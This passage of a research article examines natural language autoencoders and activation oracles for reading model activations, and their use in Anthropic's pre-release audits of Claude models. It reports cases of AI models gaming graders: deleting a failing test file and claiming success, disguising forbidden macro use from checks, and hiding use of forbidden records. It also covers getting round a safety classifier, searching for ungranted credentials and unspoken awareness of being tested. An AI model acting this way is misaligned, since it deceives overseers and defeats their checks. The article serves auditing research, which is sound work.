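Reinforcement learning then improves on the summaries. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several explanations, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each. The reward is based on the negative squared error, so an explanation that leads to an error of 0.2 gets a higher reward than one that leads to 0.5. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the explanations with higher rewards. The reconstructor also learns to bring its estimates closer to the true activations. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose even as the text became gibberish.

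The NLAs for Claude reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Their explanations also became more informative on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small. On one test, a grader classified the input from the explanation, and accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the original input would probably do well on all five, so the tests can compare NLAs but can't show that an NLA is better than reading the prompt.

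NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. A trained NLA then writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. An auditor with a long transcript has to decide in advance which parts to examine.

### The rabbit and the mouse

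Anthropic researchers had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyme before it starts writing the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6. The prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus normally continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers ran the NLA on the activation at the line break, before Opus had written any of the second line. The explanation mentioned a rabbit again and again. This is a correct prediction, but weak evidence of a plan, since a verbalizer that could recover only "carrot" and "grab it" from the activation might have guessed the rest. The researchers therefore tested whether changing the explanation would change the rhyme:

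1. They edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, which gave two activations.
3. They subtracted the first from the second to get a direction, Δ.
4. They added this direction to Opus's real activation at the line break and let it finish the couplet.

In symbols, the new activation is

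h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where α is the strength of the change. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself. Using the difference between two reconstructions has the advantage that any error the reconstructor makes in both of them cancels out.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, Opus no longer ended the line with "rabbit". It wrote, for example, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the edit succeeded only about half the time and sometimes produced strange phrases, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change Opus's rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the choice of layer may be part of the problem.

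The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added direction might have made Opus more likely to say "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another of the paper's experiments avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation and added the resulting direction, Opus gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not name any number. The researchers conclude that the explanation captured a belief that came before the choice. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which Opus responds to the added direction much as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On that reading, the activation affects the answer but could hold a copy of the instructions rather than a belief. The behaviour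 was also fragile, and did not replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

The explanation of the rabbit rhyme also invents details. It quotes the words "Wearing my white jacket", which are not in the prompt. Researchers call a false or unsupported specific claim like this a confabulation. The reconstruction score applies to the whole explanation, so readers cannot use it to tell the invented jacket from the correctly reported rabbit.

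### Why a false explanation can reconstruct well

Šekrst and Geld explain the problem by dividing an explanation into two parts. The first identifies the activation, and the second characterises it by describing what it does. For example, an explanation might state that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" (the first part) and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news (the second). The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first part alone. If so, deleting the second part would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

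Reconstruction tests whether an explanation has enough information to identify the activation, but a faithful explanation must also be right about what the activation does. Swapping Texas for California inside Claude tested what the activation does. A developer who delays a release because an NLA's text mentions an intention to deceive is relying on a claim about what the activation does, which the reconstruction score does not test.

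Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their training does not directly reward faithfulness, and they support each case study with another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that auditors have the least access to other methods in the cases where they most need them. If a model in use has a hidden objective, nobody has a record of it to compare with the explanation. They propose that NLAs report the identifying and characterising parts separately, and that auditors test a sample of the characterising claims by changing the activation. The rabbit experiment provides a fairly easy way to do this. An auditor can edit one claim and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it does not, the score gives that claim no support. If it does, the auditor can add the difference to the real activation and see whether the model behaves as the claim implies.

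In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much the score depends on individual claims. Using an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. The original explanations scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. That 2% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even so, the score evidently depends much more on the gist of an explanation than on its details. It kept 89% of its value when Dingeto paraphrased the text, but only 4% when the words that carry the content were masked.

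### Hidden codes and false details

An NLA could also get a high score by using English words as a code. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could learn to use the word "market", for example, for something unrelated to markets. A human reader would then misunderstand the text even if the reconstruction were accurate.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by rewriting the explanations, and found little evidence of one. A code that depended on exact wording or order should break if someone paraphrases the text, shuffles its bullet points or translates it into French. Each of these changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing the explanation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE a lot, but condensing also removes real information.

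Dingeto did find codes, in tiny models trained on template-based stories, where the correct content of every activation is known. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. In the explanation, she was at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94, and changing "market" or "mirror" to another false word lowered the score. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs. A separately trained reconstructor relied on the false words much less, which suggests that the code was private to the original pair. Codes may therefore be more of a danger in principle than in the NLAs now in use, but a developer could check a new NLA with a separately trained reconstructor before relying on it.

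False details are much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each claim about that text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, the NLA's explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage does not mention.

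The researchers ran the NLA on each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims appearing in several of the explanations were more likely to be true. The ten explanations are not independent, however, because the same verbalizer produced them all and neighbouring activations share much of their context. Anthropic advises reading NLA text for its themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and confirming a finding by another method before fully trusting it.

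The reconstructor is less useful for checking claims. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but this difference was unreliable for any one claim. Deleting a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text, and that deleting true claims increases the error most because they are usually the closest.

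All these results concern claims about the input, which an auditor can check by reading the input. Auditors would mostly want to use the NLA to learn about the model's reasoning, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not measure how often it is wrong about that.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because information was missing, and kept the cases in which it reliably invented a result without admitting it. The NLA's text sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake. A judge found such signs in only about 1% of cases without an invented result. However, the measurements varied a lot between training runs, and Bazzani and Mossing did not use them to compare NLAs.

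### Flow-NLA and the limits of squared error

In smaller models, false claims may become more common during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for three open models and had a judge model check each claim against the source text. A combined measure of unsupported claims and writing defects rose as the FVE rose. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Some of these claims may still be true, because the count includes anything the text does not state or imply.

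The same explanations were still informative enough for the judge, with no other information, to pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One of the paper's examples helps explain how both results are possible. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and gives the singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gives someone's real name first as Kristopher Ellis and later as Tracy Ellzell. A reader of the explanation would correctly learn that the passage reveals a person's real name, but would get the name wrong.

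Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the squared-error reward, which can fail to reward true information. Suppose activations point up, down, left or right with equal probability. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but the reconstructor still has to choose a single direction. If it chooses right, the squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the errors for the four directions are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The explanation "horizontal" therefore doesn't increase the verbalizer's reward.

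Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" settles which is correct. The verbalizer's reward combines the results at many noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ

Here ε is the added noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ measures how much of the activation remains visible through the noise. In the example with four directions, the explanation "horizontal" now scores about log 2 higher than an uninformative one, which is the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

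The table compares Flow-NLA with standard NLAs that Lek and colleagues themselves trained. The behaviour score measures how well a judge can tell from the explanation whether the model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

| Model | Method | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Classification accuracy | Behaviour score | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
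| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 79.7% | 74.9 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 72.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 84.2% | 82.4 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 84.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 77.5% | 73.6 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 69.6 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA makes fewer unsupported claims on all three models and loses little of the useful information, although the behaviour score falls on two of the models. Even in the best case, three claims in five have no support in the text. The new reward still depends on predicting the activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a true explanation.

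### Rewarding true claims, and training for too long

Bazzani and Mossing more directly rewarded the verbalizer for true claims. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, used the source text and several possible continuations to score each explanation from 1 to 9 for accuracy. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the explanations became vague. For an announcement about a Korean language programme, the ordinary NLA's explanation wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised NLA's explanation mentioned only a "likely university setting", which would not mislead an auditor but gives little information.

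The researchers then added the reward only for a final 50 steps, after 500 steps of ordinary training. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate and only slightly more vague. The one clear drawback was that the natural language autoencoder (NLA) became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activations. Their improved NLA also receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a weighted summary of activations from earlier in the text. It did better than the ordinary NLA on most of their tests.

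Some of these tests resembled an auditor's work more than reconstruction does. In one group, the NLA had to describe facts about a text that Qwen3-8B's activations reveal but the model reports poorly when asked: the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Under almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen guessed more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. However, Opus 4.8 guessed much more accurately than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor who only wanted such facts could ask a stronger model.

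In another test, Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, then one in which it marked a wrong option. A judge then had to work out from the NLA's text whether the square had caused a wrong answer or Qwen would have made the same mistake without it. A developer deciding how to repair a model needs to know this, because removing misleading hints will not help a model that does not know the answer.

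Every test score improved during the first 100 steps of training, but not all kept improving. With further training, the scores for a book's period and for describing how Qwen had solved a maths problem fell, even though reconstruction was still getting better. The scores for misleading hints and authors' ages stayed about the same. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some of this information may not be in the activations, and that some may be there but help reconstruction too little to be worth mentioning. A verbalizer with limited space can then increase its reward by replacing a useful observation with one that helps the reconstructor. The version of an NLA with the highest FVE may therefore not be the best one for an audit.

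Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. During the target model's training, small added components must predict chosen facts from its activations, which keeps those facts easy to read. In the tiny story models, new NLAs reported the chosen facts almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, 44–46% of the words they reported were in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and a deployer cannot apply it to a finished model. Most of its benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the added components.

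### Activation oracles

An NLA describes whatever its training has led it to mention, which may not be what the auditor wants to know. An activation oracle answers questions about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built oracles in *Activation Oracles* by fine-tuning copies of the target model. The oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation from the target model to the vector at each placeholder, first scaling the activation to match that vector's length.

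The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. It is trained to answer questions about hidden instructions given to the target model, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, and predict the words just before or after the activation. For an eight-billion-parameter model, training took only ten hours on one H100 GPU. The oracles can also answer questions unlike those in training. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses because it wasn't trained to express uncertainty.

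The wording of the question also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings moved the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. In one case, they asked why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can also guess from the question. If an auditor asks whether a model believes its user is Russian, a "yes" may come from the question rather than the activation. An NLA's mention of Russian is better evidence because nothing in its prompt suggested it.

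*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that, in tests, the released oracles for Qwen3 gave many answers too vague to be proved wrong. When pressed for specifics, they gave confident but made-up answers. Many of their apparent successes could be explained more simply by text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the words near the activation and answers from those. Such answers give no new information to an auditor who already has the transcript.

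Some of these weaknesses are easier to fix than others. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. In a test for flattery, this made one oracle right only 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when a case where the correct answer was "Yes" was paired with one where it was "No", the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability in the first case 83% of the time. Training the oracles on questions that were hard to answer from the nearby text alone also made them less vague.

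Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking the oracle the same question several times. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced one. An auditor looking for leads may prefer a few reliable answers to many doubtful ones. Ruling out a fault before release is harder, because the absence of an answer is not evidence that the model is sound.

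*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Galke Poech, 2026) examines four oracles, which answered between 17% and 65% of samples correctly, and looks for a reliable way to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct. With enough labelled examples, adjusting the probability that the oracle assigns to its answer word worked about as well as asking it twenty times, and used a fraction of the compute.

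An oracle can give a confident answer and still miss information that is in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles that became unable to name a particular concept after further training involving it. The original oracle could still recover the concept from the activation, but the retrained ones usually gave confident answers when they failed. Asking such an oracle repeatedly would probably produce similar mistakes, so an auditor would do better to ask a differently trained oracle as well.

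## Natural language autoencoders in Anthropic's pre-release audits

Anthropic audits its Claude models before release and publishes the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. It used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, before publishing the method. The early cards call the tool first an "activation oracle" and later an "activation verbalizer". It differs from the kind of oracle that answers questions about an activation.

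### Claude Opus 4.6: replies in Russian and a rigged calculator

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on five such transcripts, where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and searched the explanations for language names. The explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model wrote any of it, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language. An NLA that mentioned languages at random would not produce this pattern.

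In the Russian transcript, Russian appeared in the explanations before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Since the prompt contained no other reasonable cue for Russian, they suspected a fault in the training data. Some prompts might have been translated into English while their answers stayed in the original language, which would have taught the model to look for signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers later found training examples that matched this description.

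This is the best published example of an NLA leading to the cause of a fault in a Claude model. It also suggests a repair, correcting or removing the mismatched examples. The published account ends with the discovery of the data, so it does not show how well a repair worked.

In automated tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was wrong or surprising. In one test, the user asked the model to run code to solve a simple arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

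The NLA's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 while reading the problem and then used its own answer instead of the tool's. Some explanations mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but not planned to deceive.

They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool. The graph is good evidence that Opus calculated the answer early, but weaker evidence about deception, because that conclusion depends on where the NLA's text mentioned deception. The difference matters to a developer because a model that relies too much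 on its own arithmetic needs some further training, while one that plans to deceive its users may not be fit for release.

### Claude Mythos Preview: reasoning about a grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a program or another model, rewards each response. A model that learns to get high rewards from the grader instead of doing the task could behave well in training but badly in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two training transcripts in which natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanations mentioned a grader but the model's text did not.

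In one case, the model was told to complete a task without using macros. It used them anyway and set an unused variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. The NLA described this as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Anyone reading the script could have seen that it used macros. The NLA's explanation added a motive, but a careful reader would probably have suspected the same one, because an unused variable with that name has no other obvious purpose.

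In the other transcript, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The NLA's text referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens and included a worry about being penalised for deleting tests. Anthropic found SAE features for knowingly breaking a rule but none for a grader. It still trusted the NLA because the references were so frequent, and suspected that its SAE had not learned a grader feature.

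The frequency with which explanations mention grading is less convincing than it seems, because many later activations could simply contain information from the prompt, which included a statement that most of the model's reward came from making the tests pass. Anthropic did not test whether reasoning about a grader affected what the model did in either transcript.

Sometimes a monitor that read only the transcript could have caught the misbehavior. An earlier version of Mythos Preview accidentally retrieved the answer to its task from records it had been told not to read. It submitted the answer and widened the confidence interval so that the result would not look suspicious. The NLA's explanation described avoiding suspicion, but the model had also written in the transcript that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight".

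Auditors could also get different impressions of the same behaviour from different tools. In one coding session, a safety classifier blocked a dangerous setting and the model tried to enable it another way. SAE features for concealment and breaking policy became active, while the NLA's text described the approach as legitimate. Anthropic reconciled the two by concluding that the model represented its action as getting round a check, but not as wrong. That is possible, but an auditor with only the SAE labels would have thought the model more deceitful than an auditor with only the NLA would have.

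Even a correct description may not tell a developer how to change the behaviour. In another session, the model searched for credentials it had not been given, and an SAE feature labelled as unsafe and risky code was active. Weakening the feature reduced the searching, as a developer would expect from the label. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. This result fits the label too, but a developer would not have predicted it from the label alone.

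### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Safety tests can inform a release decision only if the model behaves in them roughly as it will in use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. It might also recognise the test without saying so, which is called unspoken evaluation awareness.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and gave no sign of suspecting a test, but the NLA's text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

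Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned such observations into a measurement:

1. They chose 50 tokens at random from the model's replies in each transcript, leaving out tool calls.
2. They ran the NLA on the activation at each token.
3. An automatic grader judged whether each explanation referred to being tested. Merely describing the format of the task did not count.
4. They counted the transcript as aware if at least one of the 50 explanations did.

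Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand, and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

The researchers applied the measure of evaluation awareness to seven alignment evaluations, nine capability evaluations and, for comparison, real use. It flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated 4% as the approximate level of noise. The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Only in the blackmail test did the model mention being tested in more than 5% of transcripts.

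A result only slightly above 5% does not mean much, because with 50 control transcripts the true rate in this kind of use could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The count of ten also doesn't measure how many test results were distorted. For instance, the NLA sometimes named a well-known programming benchmark when the model was being tested on it, but a model that recognises a benchmark may still do its best.

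Nobody can observe what a model believes about its situation, so the researchers checked whether the measure rose or fell as expected when they made the situation more or less like a test.

| Manipulation | What the researchers did | Measured awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and real use | Compared test transcripts with real conversations and coding sessions | Generally higher in tests |
| Steering | Added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested, on six evaluations | Rose with addition and fell with subtraction on all six |
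| Realism | Rewrote the user's prompts in 11 evaluations to resemble ordinary requests | The same or lower on all 11, though some differences were within the noise |

The steering test is probably the easiest to pass. The researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may only have been describing what they had added. The realism test is more convincing because it changed only the prompt. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. Šekrst and Geld accept that the manipulations show some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, but a model could track that difference without using it to decide how to behave.

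The percentages are useful only for comparing evaluations or conditions. An awareness score of 20% does not mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, or that it believes it is being tested 20% of the time. The score also depends on how many tokens the researchers read. If each explanation independently had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test, the chance of counting a transcript as aware would be

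1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

Reading 300 tokens would raise it to about 26%, although nothing about the model would have changed.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model states in its text. In the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate of awareness than reading the text did. This is partly because a remark about being tested is a small part of a reply thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens will usually miss it. But the NLA's explanations also didn't express awareness even at tokens right next to such remarks.

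An easier method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a follow-up question lets the model reconsider the whole conversation and notice clues it had missed at the time. Asking also depends on the model answering honestly.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the NLA just before each of the model's replies. Anthropic found evaluation awareness, mostly unspoken, in 7.6% of turns in its automated behavioural audit, and could not classify another 9.4%. The rate in real coding sessions was about 0.3%, but this comparison may exaggerate the difference between tests and real use because the situations were not equally dramatic. Alignment scores were not obviously different in the kinds of scenario that produced the most unspoken awareness, such as threats to shut the model down.

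In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also suppressed directions associated with being tested, as it had in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly through more cooperation with misuse, but remained rarer than in Opus 4.6 without suppression. This experiment, which did not need an NLA, is more useful for a release decision than the awareness rate because it estimates how much that awareness might affect the test results.

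### Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5: wider use and conflicting measures

NLAs soon became a regular part of Anthropic's audits. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that was not mentioned in the prompt or the model's output.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, describes monitoring on a larger scale. During most of the later training, every transcript was checked by probes, simple detectors of how strongly an activation points in a chosen direction. A Claude model then investigated the most worrying transcripts, mainly with an NLA. This takes much less compute than running the NLA on every transcript, but the NLA provides no information about transcripts that neither the probes nor another source has flagged.

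Some findings could help a developer fix a specific fault. In one case, Mythos 5 had to search a collection of papers exhaustively, but it stopped after a single tool call and declared that nothing relevant existed. The NLA's text mentioned running out of tokens, though the model had 2.43 million left. In another case, the model described an image it had not received, and the NLA's text repeatedly called the description a fabrication. If these explanations are right, the first fault might call for training in judging token budgets, and the second for training in honesty. Anthropic warns that an NLA's text shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about that concept or acting on it.

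Anthropic studied grader awareness in more depth, using a somewhat different version of the model. It again sampled 50 tokens per transcript, and it separated explanations that only mentioned a grader from those in which the model considered how to satisfy one. Both kinds were concentrated in the coding exercises that Anthropic considered most open to this kind of exploitation, and both became more common during training. Probes gave similar results, but Anthropic again could not find the concept with SAEs.

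The auditors then suppressed directions associated with being graded. The model's reward fell, and it became less likely to announce that it had followed instructions, praise its own conduct or describe minor choices as judgement calls. This is fairly good evidence that the model had learned these habits partly to please graders. However, they are habits of presentation, and Anthropic found no sign of serious harm to the model's alignment. Rewriting the exercises to resemble real use also reduced these habits but lowered the NLA's measure of grader awareness only modestly, so grader awareness cannot be the only cause.

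To measure evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, Anthropic sampled 300 tokens and reported the share whose explanations mentioned a test. Unlike the earlier measure, this share does not tend to rise as the sample grows. Anthropic compared it with probes and with asking the model afterwards. All three were higher overall in tests than in real use, and higher for more suspicious scenarios, but they correlated only weakly with each other.

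The methods' results differed most on the most realistic tests, which Anthropic had built from records of real coding sessions. The probe scores were about the same for these tests as for real use, but the NLA and the follow-up question both showed markedly more awareness of being tested. A developer with only the probes might decide that the tests were realistic enough to rely on, while one with only the NLA would probably keep improving them.

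### What moved the release and risk decisions

Anthropic justifies its main release decisions by what the models can do. It offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defending software, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic also described the model as the best-aligned it had trained. Since the cybersecurity findings had already ruled out general release, an alarming NLA explanation could have changed only narrower decisions, such as whether to give the model to partners at all.

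One of those narrower decisions did depend on alignment. Anthropic was concerned that Mythos Preview might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The model passed, and staff received an early version on 24 February 2026.

Mythos 5 came out in June under similar restrictions. Fable 5 is open to the public but has additional safeguards for subjects including cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 is available to trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. This division is also based on the model's capabilities.

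Anthropic separately rates alignment risk, the risk of serious harm from a model's own misaligned actions. In its risk report for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called this risk very low, but higher than for previous models. It cited the model's greater capability and autonomy, and errors it had found in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 the same rating. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card originally called the risk "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected to "very low" on 25 June.

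NLA evidence comes closest to informing one of these decisions in the assessment of Mythos 5. Anthropic noted that the model reasoned about graders more than earlier models did, which it had found mainly with NLAs, and that it voiced more evaluation awareness. Anthropic acknowledged that the risks from evaluation awareness could therefore be higher. It kept the rating because it had seen little new or frequent misbehaviour in internal use and had run experiments that made the tests seem more real to the model. It also relied on tests in real codebases, which it said the model seemed to find hard to distinguish from real use. The probes support that claim, but the NLA and the follow-up question count against it.

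In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still relied on the "very low" rating for Fable 5 and reported no new concerning alignment properties. The rating rose to "low" with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Its stated reason does not mention any description of the models' activations.

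Explanations of model internals have had more influence on training. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored labelled SAE features and sometimes fixed problems that this uncovered. One exercise required the model to delete files but, because of a bug, did not provide the tool to do so. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled as guilt over moral wrongdoing became active. Anthropic worried that rewarding such a solution could teach the model to ignore restrictions. It is unclear from the card whether Anthropic fixed this exercise.

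Anthropic also fixed some problems that its probes uncovered in Mythos 5, but it does not report the NLA's contribution separately. It never used the probe scores as a training signal, a sensible precaution because a model trained to lower a detector's score might learn to avoid detection while still misbehaving. Anthropic made no training changes in direct response to its extensive NLA work on grader awareness.

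Bazzani and Mossing write that developers commonly use NLAs in pre-deployment audits, but both of their examples come from Anthropic's audits of Claude. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, based its assessment of Mythos 5 on other evidence. It tested the model on 38 difficult software tasks, using the same kind of remote access that customers have, and received some background information from Anthropic. METR wanted to know whether Mythos 5 could automate AI research, and testing the model on hard tasks is a more direct way to find out than reading descriptions of its activations.

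### Whether the auditors could have guessed the causes

If NLAs have not determined releases, their main practical contribution so far is to suggest why a model misbehaved. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) doubt that auditors needed an NLA even for that in *Would This Change Your Answer?* Three of the paper's four authors also worked on the original NLA paper, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the method.

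The objection is that a language model could have proposed each published cause from a description of the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four cases from the NLA paper: the replies in Russian, the calculator, the planned rhyme about a rabbit, and a fault called answer thrashing. In answer thrashing, Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer to a maths problem, such as 48, although its working repeatedly led to the right answer, 24. The reported cause was that the model had memorised the problem with a wrong answer.

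Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 were given a description of each behaviour without its cause and asked for their five best hypotheses, ten times each. Both models had finished training before the NLA paper appeared, so they could not have remembered the answers from it. A newer model judged whether any hypothesis matched the published cause.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
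|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the wrong language | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Misreported calculator result | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Planned rhyme | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

The NLA paper partly supports the objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that memorised wrong answers caused answer thrashing before they used an NLA to study it, and the rhyme experiment repeated an earlier finding about another Claude model. Only the language and calculator cases could be examples of an NLA suggesting a new cause, and in the calculator case both models' first guess was the cause every time.

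The language case is less clear. Opus 4.5 had the right cause among its first three guesses in only six of ten attempts. If that rate is accurate and the attempts are independent, three attempts would still miss the cause about 6% of the time, and the developer might have up to nine guesses to check. Karvonen and colleagues also knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so their choice of details may have helped Opus 4.5. Still, the right guess would not have been difficult to check, because a developer could search the training data for English prompts with Russian answers without any theory about how the model saw its users. Anthropic's auditors traced some of Mythos Preview's unwanted behaviour to its training data with a similarly simple search for key phrases.

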